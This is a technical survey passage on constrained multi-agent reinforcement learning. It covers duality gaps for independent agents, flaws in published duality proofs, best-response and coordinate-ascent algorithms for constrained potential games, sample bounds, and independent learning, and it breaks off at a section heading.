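The single-agent proof needs the set of occupancy measures to be convex, so that the average of any two is also the occupancy measure of some policy. With one state and one step, an occupancy measure is the probabilities of the four action pairs. Averaging "both always choose 1" and "both always choose 2" puts half the weight on each matching pair and none on the mismatches. Independent agents cannot produce this distribution, because each would have to choose action 2 half the time, and they would then mismatch half the time.

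In general, if p₁₂ is the probability that agent 1 chooses action 1 and agent 2 chooses action 2, and so on, independence requires

p₁₁ p₂₂ = p₁₂ p₂₁.

For the average above, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. Products of probabilities do not form a convex set, so the proof fails.

The curve of best achievable reward against budget shows the same thing. The agents can earn 3 with a budget of 0 and 4 with a budget of 1, so a single agent could earn at least 3.5 with a budget of 1/2. For independent agents, the curve stays flat at 3 until the budget reaches 4/9, then bends upwards, reaching 3.09 at 1/2. Any straight line that touches the curve at 1/2 therefore falls below it somewhere else.

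If both agents could see the same coin toss, they could choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. They would earn 3.5, which is exactly the dual value, at a cost of 1/2. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) proved in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for every team with a common reward, the dual value is the most the team could earn by coordinating. With the Lagrange multiplier fixed and the constraints removed, the team has a best policy that never randomises, so the agents can follow it without coordinating. The dual value is therefore the same whether or not the team can coordinate. A team that can coordinate is a single agent and has no duality gap, so the most it can earn equals the dual value. The gap is what the team loses by randomising independently, and it is positive exactly when independent agents cannot carry out any of the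 best coordinated policies.

Chen and colleagues also wrote the team's problem in terms of occupancy measures. The result is the linear program for a CMDP plus a set of quadratic equations, which require the probabilities in each state to factor into the agents' separate choices. No efficient algorithm is known for problems of this type. The difficulty comes from combining limits with multiple agents. A single agent with limits can solve a linear program, and a team without limits can use ordinary planning because its best policy needs no randomness.

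### Pricing in practice

Researchers used the pricing method for teams before anyone had checked whether strong duality holds. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) presents three versions. One uses a central policy that chooses every agent's actions, so the team is a single agent and there is no duality gap. Another gives each agent its own policy, value estimates and multipliers. The third trains separate policies with shared value estimates. A gap can arise in the last two versions because the agents' policies are separate.

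Alatur and colleagues call the experimental results of this line of work good but note that it has no theoretical guarantees. Good results are consistent with the counterexample, which proves that some games have a gap. Nobody has shown how common or large these gaps are in the tasks people care about. If the players would gain little from a shared coin, the single-agent method should do little harm.

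Chen and colleagues showed that with a duality gap, the reward still approaches at least the best value that independent agents can safely achieve, but their bound on the violation includes a term of twice the gap that does not shrink however long the algorithm runs. In their example, which has a gap of 3/4, the policy breaks a limit in every round even if the agents make no errors in computation.

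They also tried a method without prices, in which the agents improve the reward while all limits hold and otherwise try to satisfy one of the limits they are breaking. This method gets close to the optimum in the example where pricing fails. But in another example, pricing finds the optimum in a single iteration, while this method never satisfies the limit from some starting points. It works best when the effect of a joint action is close to the sum of the effects of the agents' individual actions, which is not true of collisions.

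These results are about finding the best joint policy for a team, which is a stronger requirement than finding an equilibrium. In the two-by-two game, always choosing action 1 is an equilibrium, and the agents can find it without a clever algorithm. So the hardness of the team's problem does not by itself make equilibria hard to find. Alatur and colleagues use this fact in their algorithm, in which the agents take turns improving their policies.

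### A zero gap is not enough

Alatur and colleagues changed the game slightly to remove the duality gap. The reward is now 4 if both agents choose action 2 and is 3 otherwise, so the average reward is 3 + xy. The cost and its limit stay the same. The best permitted reward is 3.5, for instance when agent 1 always chooses action 2 and agent 2 does so half the time. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the cost term cancels the extra reward, and the Lagrangian is 3.5 for every pair of policies. This equals the best permitted reward, so strong duality holds.

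However, every pair now solves the priced problem, including pairs that break the limit and permitted pairs that are not equilibria. For example, if both agents choose action 2 half the time, they earn 3.25 at a cost of 1/4, but either could raise the reward to 3.5 by always choosing action 2. A single agent is similarly indifferent in the Go or Wait problem, but it can recover the right policy by averaging the occupancy measures from its training run. Independent agents generally can't do this, because the average may again require a shared coin.

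### Prices for one agent at a time

Strong duality holds if only one agent chooses its policy. If we fix agent 2's policy at its optimal value in the original game, y = 0.71, agent 1's reward is about 2.29 + 1.12x and its cost is 0.71x, which must not exceed 1/2. This is a CMDP of the same kind as Go or Wait. Agent 1's best choice is x = 0.71, and the correct Lagrange multiplier is the extra reward per unit of extra cost, 1.12/0.71 ≈ 1.59. With this multiplier, the dual value is 3.09, which equals the true optimum, so there is no duality gap. Agent 2's problem is the same by symmetry.

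A Lagrange multiplier of 1.59 thus supports the best equilibrium when each agent takes the other's policy as given, but no multiplier supports it when the agents choose together. At 1.59, the agents could raise the Lagrangian to 3.79 if both switched to action 1. Neither can achieve this alone, and a Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains that one agent can make alone.

The same reasoning applies to any constrained Markov game with finitely many states and actions. In equilibrium, each agent's policy solves the CMDP that the others' policies create, so there is a correct multiplier for each agent's limit. But the multipliers can differ between agents, even if the limit is the same. At the equilibrium x = 5/8, y = 4/5, for example, agent 1's multiplier is 1.75 and agent 2's is 1.4. Of the equilibria with xy = 1/2, only the one with x = y has the same multiplier for both agents. An algorithm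 with one multiplier for a shared limit would therefore miss the others, which is a reason to give each agent its own.

*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) was an early attempt to solve constrained games using duality in each agent's own control problem. Each agent's correct Lagrange multiplier depends on the other agents' policies. The duality argument shows that suitable multipliers exist at an equilibrium, but gives no way to find them before the equilibrium is known.

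### A theorem that appears to say the opposite

*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, AAAI 2025) states that strong duality does hold for potential games with a shared constraint, assuming strict feasibility.

The two-by-two game meets this assumption. Either agent can bring the cost to 0 by always choosing action 1, which leaves a margin of 1/2. The common reward is also a potential function for the game. According to the theorem, the gap should be zero, but it is 0.41. The counterexample therefore shows that the theorem is wrong for agents that act independently.

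The proof wrongly assumes that the set of achievable probabilities of states and actions is convex. Feng and colleagues write the Lagrangian as a linear function of these probabilities and apply a minimax theorem that requires convexity. The set is convex if the agents can coordinate their random choices, but not if they act independently, as Feng and colleagues' definition of a Nash equilibrium requires. They adapted the proof from a 2022 paper by Chen, Ma and Zhou on correlated equilibria, where agents do coordinate. If the two agents in the example can base their choices on a shared coin flip, both sides of the duality equation are 3.5 and the result is correct.

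*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), which proves strong duality for teams with incomplete information about the state, also uses a minimax theorem that needs a convex set of policies. The first thing to check in any such claim is whether the policies are independent.

Feng and colleagues' algorithm does not depend on the faulty theorem. In each round, the agents find an equilibrium of the unconstrained game, with costs weighted by the current Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm then updates the multiplier based on the cost. At the end, it picks one round at random and returns the policies from that round. The analysis applies duality to one agent at a time, with the other agents' policies fixed, which is valid.

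Feng and colleagues' bound on the expected amount by which the drawn policy exceeds the limit is also wrong. The bound shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, but in Go or Wait, a one-player potential game that satisfies their assumption, the expected excess stays near 0.09 however long the run. The multiplier settles into a cycle in which the agent goes in one round out of ten, so a random draw has a 10% chance of returning "always go", which exceeds the limit by 0.9. The proof fails because it compares each round with a different multiplier, while the lemma it uses allows only one for the whole run. A bound on the average cost over all rounds is still justified, but it allows safe rounds to make up for unsafe ones.

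The paper includes a useful test for strict feasibility. For each agent, the test treats all the others as a single opponent that tries to maximize the cost. This gives a two-player zero-sum game, which is much easier to solve than a general one. If every agent can keep the cost below the limit even against such an opponent, strict feasibility holds in its stronger, uniform version.

### Permitted choices that move

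A coupled constraint makes each agent's permitted policies depend on the other agents' policies, so changes that are each permitted alone can break the limit when made together. If both agents in the two-by-two game choose action 2 half the time, either one may switch to always choosing it, which raises the cost to exactly 1/2. If both switch at once, the cost rises to 1, which exceeds the limit.

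The permitted set can also change abruptly. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) give an example in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*. Two players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers must not lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If one player picks exactly 1/2, the other can pick anything. If the first player then moves slightly above 1/2, the other can no longer pick anything below 1/2. A best response can jump in the same way, so a procedure that relies on small, smooth adjustments may never converge.

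Even finding a permitted starting point can be hard. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that this is NP-hard in general when the permitted set is convex for each player separately but not for all players jointly. Alatur and colleagues point out that the task is easy with only one limit on an expected cost. The agents can ignore their rewards and jointly minimise the cost, which never requires them to randomise. With several limits, the best policy for one cost may be bad for another, and the agents may again need to randomise to satisfy them all.

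The difficulty of computing an equilibrium also depends on whether the players have their own constraints or share one. In two-player zero-sum games with suitably curved payoffs, equilibria are easy to compute if there are no coupled constraints. Jordan and Kamgarpour report that the problem becomes intractable if each player has its own coupled constraint, but stays tractable if the players share one constraint and the set of permitted joint choices is convex. The convexity condition is restrictive, and the two-by-two game violates it for the same reason as the crossing game.

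### Hard even without limits

The two-by-two game is an easier case because its agents share a reward. When rewards differ and there is no potential function, an improvement for one agent can be a loss for another, so no single quantity rises as the agents learn, and there is no joint Lagrangian to optimise.

Learning agents also change one another's environment. Diddigi and colleagues warn that what an agent has learned may become obsolete as the others explore. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, explain that an agent needs to know which states another policy would have led to before it can judge whether that policy would have been better. Those states depend on the other agents' policies, which keep changing and which an independent learner cannot see.

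Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-shot game with two players. No efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-hard problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Computing a constrained Nash equilibrium is at least as hard, because an unconstrained game is a constrained game whose constraints never bind.

For one-shot games, the usual solution is a weaker equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium. A common signal coordinates the agents, and each must decide whether to follow the plan before hearing its recommendation. Agents can reach this equilibrium on average, without communicating, if each has "no regret", meaning that over time it does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done.

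This workaround is mostly unavailable in Markov games. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang that even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute in a discounted Markov game if the policies must be stationary. Independent agents can all achieve no regret in one-shot games, but Foster, Golowich and Kakade found in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this result does not extend to Markov games. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that the obstacle is computational, because such an algorithm would have to solve a PPAD-hard problem.

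Yorulmaz and colleagues study the case where policies may depend on time. They show that, under a standard conjecture about PPAD problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only a moderate number of policies, and that this holds for every fixed discount factor. But they also give an algorithm for independent learning in general Markov games. Its worst-case running time grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial, provided that one gives up on stationary policies and Nash equilibria.

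Coupled constraints can remove the computational advantage of correlated equilibria over Nash equilibria, even in one-shot games. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) proved that computing a correlated equilibrium under such constraints is already PPAD-complete with two players. In their construction, one player's cost limits force it to choose each action as often as another player does. With suitable rewards, this makes finding a correlated equilibrium equivalent to finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The construction uses own constraints, so the player being copied, which has no limits itself, may deviate even if this makes the copier break its limits. A shared constraint would rule out such deviations.

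### How far behind are the algorithms?

Kushwaha and colleagues say that algorithms for constrained Nash equilibria are "not well-developed", which is fair for games in general, for two reasons. The first is that researchers have neglected the problem. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* observes that most work on computing equilibria has ignored constraints, and Kushwaha and colleagues say that most research on safe multi-agent learning deals with cooperative teams. More research could change that. The second is that the problem is computationally hard, which more research probably won't change, because an efficient algorithm for all constrained Markov games would also solve problems that researchers believe are intractable even without constraints.

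The verdict is too pessimistic for games with special structure. By the time the survey was revised in April 2026, Alatur and colleagues had already proved that their turn-taking algorithm finds approximate equilibria in constrained potential games, and others had removed the need to take turns. Work on unconstrained games is also turning to special structure. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) cites the hardness results to justify assuming an approximate potential function.

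Given the two-by-two game, the two approaches that Kushwaha and colleagues suggest, best-response dynamics and a separate Lagrangian for each agent, make sense. Both treat each agent's problem as a CMDP with the other agents' policies fixed, where strong duality still holds. Neither requires a Lagrange multiplier at which the agents' joint choice is optimal, and no such multiplier exists in this game.

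## Taking turns: best-response dynamics

A natural way to look for an equilibrium is to have the agents take turns switching to a best response while the others keep their policies fixed. If every agent's policy is already a best response to the others, the policies form an equilibrium. Each step solves a single-agent CMDP, so the duality gap that makes a joint Lagrangian fail does not arise.

However, the agents may never stop changing their strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so two players who take turns best-responding cycle forever. Planners for robots and racing cars often use this procedure anyway, under the name iterated best response. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, warn that it need not converge in general constrained games, and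 that each step requires solving a full constrained control problem.

Proving that the procedure stops requires a quantity that rises with every change and cannot rise forever, such as a potential function.

### The potential function

The standard example is a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources and the benefit of a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes each driver 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, so with three cars each driver needs 30 minutes. Road B takes each driver 15 minutes times the number of cars on it. The potential is minus the sum, over both roads, of the travel time with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the actual number of cars on that road.

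If all three drivers take road A, the potential is −(10 + 20 + 30) = −60. If one of them moves to road B, its journey shortens from 30 minutes to 15, and the potential becomes −(10 + 20) − 15 = −45. The driver's reward and the potential both rise by 15. No driver can then gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium. Total travel time falls by 35 minutes, more than the change in potential, because the two drivers who stay on road A also save 10 minutes each.

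In a Markov game, the same condition applies to the agents' expected values over a whole run. A function Φ of the joint policy is a potential function if

J_i(π_i', π₋ᵢ) − J_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(π_i', π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π_i, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every change of its policy from π_i to π_i', and all policies π₋ᵢ of the others. If all agents have the same reward, their common value is a potential function.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) traces potential games to Robert Rosenthal's work in 1973 and notes that one-shot potential games and congestion games are equivalent. A Markov game may have no potential function even if the agents play a congestion game in every state, because an agent's choice also affects which states come next, and those states may matter differently to different agents. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023)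 describes two obstacles to using the theory: few realistic examples provably have a potential function, and checking whether a given game has one is hard. The easy cases are games with identical rewards and games in which the agents' actions do not affect the state.

### The algorithm

The algorithm of Alatur and colleagues adapts a method that Song, Mei and Bai had proposed in 2021 for potential games without limits. The game lasts H steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and policies may depend on the time step. The agents choose an accuracy ε and proceed as follows:

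1. Start from a joint policy that satisfies every limit.
2. Each agent takes the others' current policies as fixed and solves the resulting CMDP to within ε/2. The new policy must keep every limit satisfied. The agent records how much its value would rise.
3. If the largest gain exceeds ε/2, the agent with that gain adopts its new policy, and the others keep theirs. The agents then return to step 2.
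4. If no gain exceeds ε/2, they stop.

This is coordinate ascent. It climbs the potential function by changing one variable, an agent's policy, at a time. The agents don't need to know the potential function, because each looks only at its own value.

In the crossing game with a shared limit of 0.1 on the collision risk pq, suppose both drivers start by always waiting and ε is 0.1. Each would gain 1 by always going. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favor of driver 1, the strategies become p = 1, q = 0. In the next round, driver 2 can gain 0.1 by going 10% of the time, which is more than ε/2 = 0.05, so driver 2 switches. At p = 1, q = 0.1, neither driver can gain, and the algorithm stops. If it had broken the tie in favor of driver 2, it would have stopped at p = 0.1, q = 1.

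The proof that the algorithm always stops has three steps.

First, the potential can rise by only a limited amount. Take the starting policies and replace them with any other joint policy, one agent at a time. Each replacement changes the potential by the change in that agent's value, which is at most H. After n replacements, the potential has risen by at most nH. (The joint policies along the way may break the limits, but the potential function covers those policies too.)

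Second, each time an agent adopts a new policy, its value rises by more than ε/2, so the potential does too. The agents can therefore change policies fewer than nH ÷ (ε/2) = 2nH/ε times.

Third, the final policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. When the algorithm stops, no agent can gain more than ε/2 by switching to its computed response. The true best response is at most ε/2 better than the computed one, so no agent can gain more than ε. The final policies also satisfy the limits, because the initial policies did and every change preserved this.

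With two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 240 rounds. It grows in proportion to 1/ε, so each further decimal place of precision can take ten times as many rounds. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* cites evidence that computing an equilibrium of a potential game is likely intractable for any method when ε is exponentially small.

The proof does not require the agent with the largest gain to move, so the agents could instead take turns in a fixed order, each switching policy whenever it gains more than ε/2, and stop when a full cycle brings no change. This would save some computation, since the published version solves n CMDPs per round and uses only one of the solutions. For games without constraints, Guo and colleagues propose a variant that needs less computation. The agent with the largest improvement still moves, but each agent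 optimises only its choice at a single step instead of computing a full best response.

The algorithm finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In the two-by-two game of the previous section, if both agents start with action 1, the algorithm stops immediately with a reward of 3, although independent policies within the limit can earn 3.09.

### Why the start must be permitted

If the agents start outside the limits, the algorithm may leave them there. Suppose both drivers at the crossing always go, so they always collide. Each driver's best permitted response is to go 10% of the time, which would lower its reward by 0.9. Neither driver would increase its reward by switching, so the algorithm stops immediately with a collision risk of 1.

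A slight violation can have the same effect. At p = 1, q = 0.11, either driver would have to give up some reward to bring the risk back to 0.1, so neither does. A small overshoot that is often tolerable in an ordinary CMDP can thus become permanent in this algorithm. Alatur and colleagues warn of this problem and so require a CMDP solver that never exceeds a limit, even slightly.

Finding a permitted start is easy with one limit, as the previous section explained, but can be very hard with several. Alatur and colleagues give a second easy case, in which each agent has its own state that the others cannot influence, and every cost is the sum of separate contributions from each agent. To find a permitted start in this case, each agent finds the policy that minimizes its largest contribution to any cost.

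This works with a single limit but can fail with several, even for one agent. Suppose an agent must keep one cost at or below 0.1 and another at or below 0.9, and the two costs always add up to 1. Only costs of 0.1 and 0.9 meet both limits, but the rule gives 0.5 and 0.5, which breaks the first. A linear program over all the agents' occupancy measures would find a permitted start in this case, since the costs and limits are linear in them.

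For games in general, we still have to assume that the agents start from a permitted policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour make the same assumption for a method in which the agents move simultaneously. In practice, engineers often have a cautious policy to start from, such as one in which every vehicle stands still.

### Learning from samples

If the agents don't already know how the environment behaves, they have to estimate from experience how much each new policy would gain. Alatur and colleagues have the agents run each policy many times and average the rewards, so that each estimated value is within ε/8 of the true one with high probability. A measured gain above ε/2 is then a true gain above ε/4, and the bound on the number of rounds doubles to 4nH/ε.

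Most of the cost lies in solving the CMDPs. The number of samples depends on whether the agents have a simulator that they can set to any state and action. With a simulator, the number is at most of the order of

n · |S| · H⁸ · (|A_1| + … + |A_n|) / (ε³ζ²),

where |S| is the number of states and |A_i| the number of agent i's actions. Constants, logarithms and a smaller term are left out. The Slater constant ζ is the size of the margin that strict feasibility guarantees.

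The solver in this version uses a Lagrange multiplier, with a limit slightly stricter than the real one to allow for estimation errors. It averages the occupancy measures of its successive policies to obtain a single policy, which is valid because only one agent updates its policy at a time.

Without a simulator, the agents must learn by acting in the real environment, and they should stay within the limit while they do so. The bound then becomes

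n · |S|² · H¹⁰ · (|A_1| + … + |A_n|) / (ε⁵c²).

The margin c is at most ζ, and its condition is harder to meet in practice. Before it starts to explore, each agent must be able to obtain a policy that keeps the cost at least c below the limit, whatever permitted policies the others use. Both bounds cover only games with one limit, because the single-agent solvers they rely on handle only one.

The bounds depend on the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, rather than the product that a central planner would face, but their other factors can be large. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. With six steps and ε, ζ and c all equal to 0.1, the factors H⁸/(ε³ζ²) and H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²) alone are about 170 billion and 600 trillion. These are worst-case guarantees, and real runs may need far fewer samples. Alatur and colleagues leave open whether the factor 1/ε⁵ is inherent to the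 problem or comes only from their method.

### Two experiments

Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small problems. In both, the agents knew the environment, so the experiments don't measure how many samples learning takes.

The first is the four-by-four grid from the previous section, with its limit of 0.1 on expected collisions. The agents start in the bottom left corner and have six steps to reach a target worth 10, with smaller rewards of 1 and 2 on the way. They share the sum of their rewards. The agents collide when they are in the same cell, unless it is the start or the target.

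Averaged over 20 runs, the agents' possible gains fell to zero within about five rounds, while the cost rose from 0 to about 0.1. In the resulting policies, agent 1 always takes the same route. Agent 2 avoids that route 90% of the time and, the other 10%, takes a route that leads to a collision. As in Go or Wait, the agents use the whole budget by randomising.

The second problem has eight agents, two states (safe and unsafe), and two steps. Each agent chooses one of four actions, A to D. An action's reward grows with the number of agents who choose it, and for the same number of agents, D gives the highest reward. If more than four agents choose the same action in the safe state, the game moves to the unsafe state, where rewards are much lower. The game returns to the safe state only if exactly two agents choose each action. There is a cost of 1 if more than four agents choose the same action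 in the unsafe state on the first step, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

Over 50 runs, the agents' gains fell to zero in about 18 rounds. Alatur and colleagues report that on the first step in the unsafe state, the agents split equally between C and D, though all would have preferred D without the limit. On the second step, when nothing further was at stake, they all chose D.

This is the only test with separate rewards, and it supports the theory less than it seems to. The published version of the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the game may not have a potential function, in which case the theorem does not apply. Also, the game starts in the unsafe state half the time, and the cost can arise only in that state on the first step, so the expected cost can never exceed 0.5. If the description is complete, no policy could break the limit, so the limit cannot explain why the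 agents divided between C and D.

### When the potential is only approximate

Because few Markov games have an exact potential function, Das and Eksin use an α-potential, which may misjudge the effect of a change by up to α:

|[Φ(π_i', π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π_i, π₋ᵢ)] − [J_i(π_i', π₋ᵢ) − J_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ)]| ≤ α.

Their algorithm applies the same coordinate ascent to discounted games with any number of limits. The agents have a simulator and a CMDP solver that never breaks a limit. An adopted change still raises the agent's true value by more than ε/4, but the potential is now certain to rise by only ε/4 − α. ε must therefore be greater than 4α to guarantee that the potential rises every time.

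The rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1, so a change of policy can alter an agent's value by at most 2/(1 − γ). By the same replacement argument as before, the potential can rise by at most nα' in total, where α' = α + 2/(1 − γ). Dividing this by the rise per round gives at most

4nα'/(ε − 4α)

rounds. With two agents, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this is 268 rounds if α is 1 and 4,048 if α is 2.4. At α = 2.5 the guarantee disappears. The theorem also assumes that the agents know α, and Das and Eksin report no experiment.

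Guo and colleagues showed that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an α-potential for some α, but for many of these games the theorem's guarantee is uninformative. For example, the function that is zero everywhere is an α-potential with α at most 2/(1 − γ), because its error for each change is the full change in the agent's value. With α = 2/(1 − γ), the theorem guarantees only that no agent can gain more than about 8/(1 − γ), which is four times the largest possible gain. Every permitted joint policy satisfies this bound, including the one the agents started with.

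The guarantee is meaningful only if 4α is smaller than the largest possible gain, 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the largest gain is 200, so α must be below 50. For 4α to be below 5% of the largest gain, α must be below 2.5.

The factor of 4 comes from setting aside fixed shares of ε for errors in the estimates and in the CMDP solutions. If the agents made both kinds of error very small by taking more samples, and lowered the threshold for adopting a change accordingly, the same argument would work for any ε above α.

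Whether α is small enough depends on the game. Guo and colleagues give a numerical method for bounding it and work out two cases by hand. In the first, the agents form a team, but each one's reward differs slightly from the common goal. The bound on α grows with these differences, so the theorem is most useful when the agents' rewards are close to the common goal.

In the second case, the agents play a congestion game in every state, and the way they use the resources affects the next state. The bound on α increases with the number of states and resources and is inversely proportional to the number of agents. Each agent's reward is also divided by the number of agents, so adding agents does not improve the bound relative to what an agent can earn.

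### Whose limits count

Both convergence proofs depend on treating the constraints as shared, which means a player can make only changes that keep all of them satisfied. Das and Eksin describe an equilibrium as one where no player can gain while satisfying "its own constraints", but their formal definition requires changes to satisfy every constraint. Alatur and colleagues define permitted changes in the same way.

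The proofs require each agent to respect the other agents' limits as well as its own, because the current joint policy must always be permitted. Each agent can then keep its current policy, so its best response is never worse than that policy. If agents had to respect only their own limits, one agent's change could push another over its limit. The second agent would then have to get back within its limit even at a loss, and the potential would fall.

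This can go on forever, as a small example shows. Two robots share a job, and each dislikes working. Robot 1 works with probability p and earns −p, and robot 2 works with probability q and earns −q. Each has one limit:

- Robot 1 may not fall more than 0.1 behind robot 2, so q − p ≤ 0.1.
- Robot 2 must make sure that enough work gets done, so p + q ≥ 0.9.

The game has the potential function −p − q. It satisfies even the uniform version of strict feasibility, because a robot that always works strictly satisfies its own limit whatever the other robot does. The only equilibrium under own constraints is p = 0.4 and q = 0.5.

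Suppose the robots start at p = q = 0.9, which satisfies both limits, and take turns, with robot 1 moving first. Robot 1's best response is to work as little as its limit allows, p = max(0, q − 0.1). Robot 2's is q = max(0, 0.9 − p). The first four moves are:

| Robot that moves | p | q | Potential | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.7 | none |
| Robot 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 | none |
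| Robot 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | robot 2's |
| Robot 2 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | robot 1's |

Robot 1 then has to return to p = 0.8, and the cycle starts again. When robot 1 stops working, it stays within its own limit but leaves robot 2 with too little work done. Robot 2 makes up for it, which leaves robot 1 too far behind. Each of these corrections lowers the potential by 0.8 and cancels an earlier gain. Over a full cycle, the robots work 40% and 50% of the time on average, the same as in the equilibrium, but they never reach the equilibrium itself.

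When each robot has its own constraint, it does not help to let the robot with the largest gain move, as the algorithm of Alatur and colleagues does. Starting from p = q = 0.9, robot 2 has the largest gain, so it drops to 0, and robot 1 then drops to 0 as well. Neither robot can reduce its work any further, so the algorithm stops with no work done and robot 2's limit violated.

If both limits bind both robots, taking turns converges. Robot 1 moves to p = 0.8 and robot 2 to q = 0.1, as before. Play stops there because the total would drop below 0.9 if robot 1 reduced its work further. This is an equilibrium under the shared reading, though not under own constraints, and robot 1 does most of the work. If robot 2 had moved first, play would have stopped at p = 0.9, q = 0. The more even split p = 0.4, q = 0.5 is also an equilibrium under the shared reading, but the robots do not reach it from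 this start.

Own constraints do not always cause cycles. At the crossing, suppose driver 1 tolerates a collision risk of 0.1, driver 2 tolerates 0.3, and they start at p = 1, q = 0.1 with driver 2 moving first. Driver 2 raises q to 0.3, driver 1 lowers p to 0.33, driver 2 raises q to 0.9, and after three more moves they reach the only equilibrium, p = 0.1, q = 1. But each of driver 2's moves breaks driver 1's limit, and the potential goes up and down, so the proof does not apply here even though the drivers reach equilibrium. The proof does apply to own constraints when each agent's costs depend only on its own policy, because no agent can then push another over a limit.

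An application to air traffic makes the restriction explicit. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) uses best-response dynamics to relieve sectors of airspace that have more flights than they can handle. It proves that, in one version of its model, the dynamics stop if no agent is allowed to overload a sector that was previously within its capacity. This rule protects everyone's capacity, as a shared constraint does, but some sectors are already overloaded when play starts, so the paper notes that the agents may settle on an equilibrium in which overloads remain.

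## Learning at the same time, without taking turns

Turn-taking requires someone to decide whose turn it is, and every other agent has to keep its policy fixed during that turn. Competing firms may refuse to do this, and a data centre that spreads requests over many servers may not have time to exchange the necessary messages. But if all the agents learn at once, each one's environment and set of permitted policies keep changing while it learns.

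Suppose both drivers at the crossing must keep the collision risk pq at or below 0.1, and both start by always waiting. Each finds the crossing empty, so its best response is to always go. If both switch at once, they collide every time. Each driver's best response is then to go 10% of the time, and if both do so, the risk falls to 0.01. The crossing is nearly empty again, so both return to always going. They alternate forever between certain collision and more caution than the limit requires, although each change would have met the limit if the other driver had kept the same policy.

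*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) proposes an algorithm that replaces these jumps with small steps. It applies to games with a potential function and one limit on a common cost. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the cost, but not the other agents' actions, rewards or policies.

### The algorithm

If every agent takes a small step that raises its own value, the joint step increases the potential function Φ, even though no agent has access to Φ. The point that maximizes Φ within the constraint is a constrained Nash equilibrium, so the agents need to increase Φ without violating the constraint. A Lagrange multiplier is unreliable here because of the duality gap.

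Jordan and colleagues instead break the problem into a series of easier ones. Given the current joint policy π^t, the next one should maximise

Φ(π) − (1/2η)‖π − π^t‖²

subject to

J_c(π) + (1/2η)‖π − π^t‖² + β ≤ d.

Here ‖π − π^t‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the agents' action probabilities, η is a step size, and β is a small safety margin.

The squared term in the objective makes this a proximal update, which penalises moving far from the current policy. If η is small enough, the penalty outweighs the irregular shape of Φ, and the objective has a single peak. The same term in the constraint makes the set of allowed policies convex, so a search by small steps cannot get stuck before reaching the optimum. It also makes the constraint stricter than the real limit, so an exact solution always has a cost of at most d − β. As the updates get smaller, the extra strictness shrinks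 towards zero, leaving only the margin β.

The agents solve each of these problems approximately, by repeating the following steps:

1. They all play with their current policies, and each estimates the expected cost from what it observes.
2. If the estimate is below d − β plus a tolerance, each agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. Otherwise, each changes its policy in the direction that lowers the common cost. Either way, the step includes a pull back towards the agent's part of π^t.
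3. The tolerance shrinks towards zero, so the limit becomes stricter as the search goes on.

After a set number of repetitions, the agents adopt one of the later policies that passed the cost test, chosen at random, and start on the next problem.

An agent uses the actions it took in each episode to estimate which direction to adjust its policy. It makes those actions more likely in proportion to the episode's total reward, or less likely in proportion to the episode's cost. These estimates become extremely noisy if some actions are very rare, so every action keeps a small minimum probability.

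At the crossing, suppose both drivers start at p = q = 0.2 and use a step size of 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the margin, the tolerance and the pull back. Both drivers raise their probability to 0.25, 0.30 and then 0.35, where the risk is 0.12. They then lower it to 0.33 and then 0.316, where the risk is just under the limit of 0.1, and the next step takes them over the limit again. With shrinking steps, they would settle near p = q = 0.32.

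This equilibrium has the lowest total reward, and it is fragile. When the drivers lower the risk, each driver's step is proportional to the other's probability of going. If driver 1 goes slightly more often, driver 2 backs off more, and the difference between them grows. With noisy estimates, chance would probably decide which driver yields.

The agents still need some coordination. They must all run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may count as implicit coordination. The proof also assumes that the agents all make the same random choice of policy at the end of each search, which they could arrange by agreeing on a list of random numbers in advance.

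### What the guarantee requires

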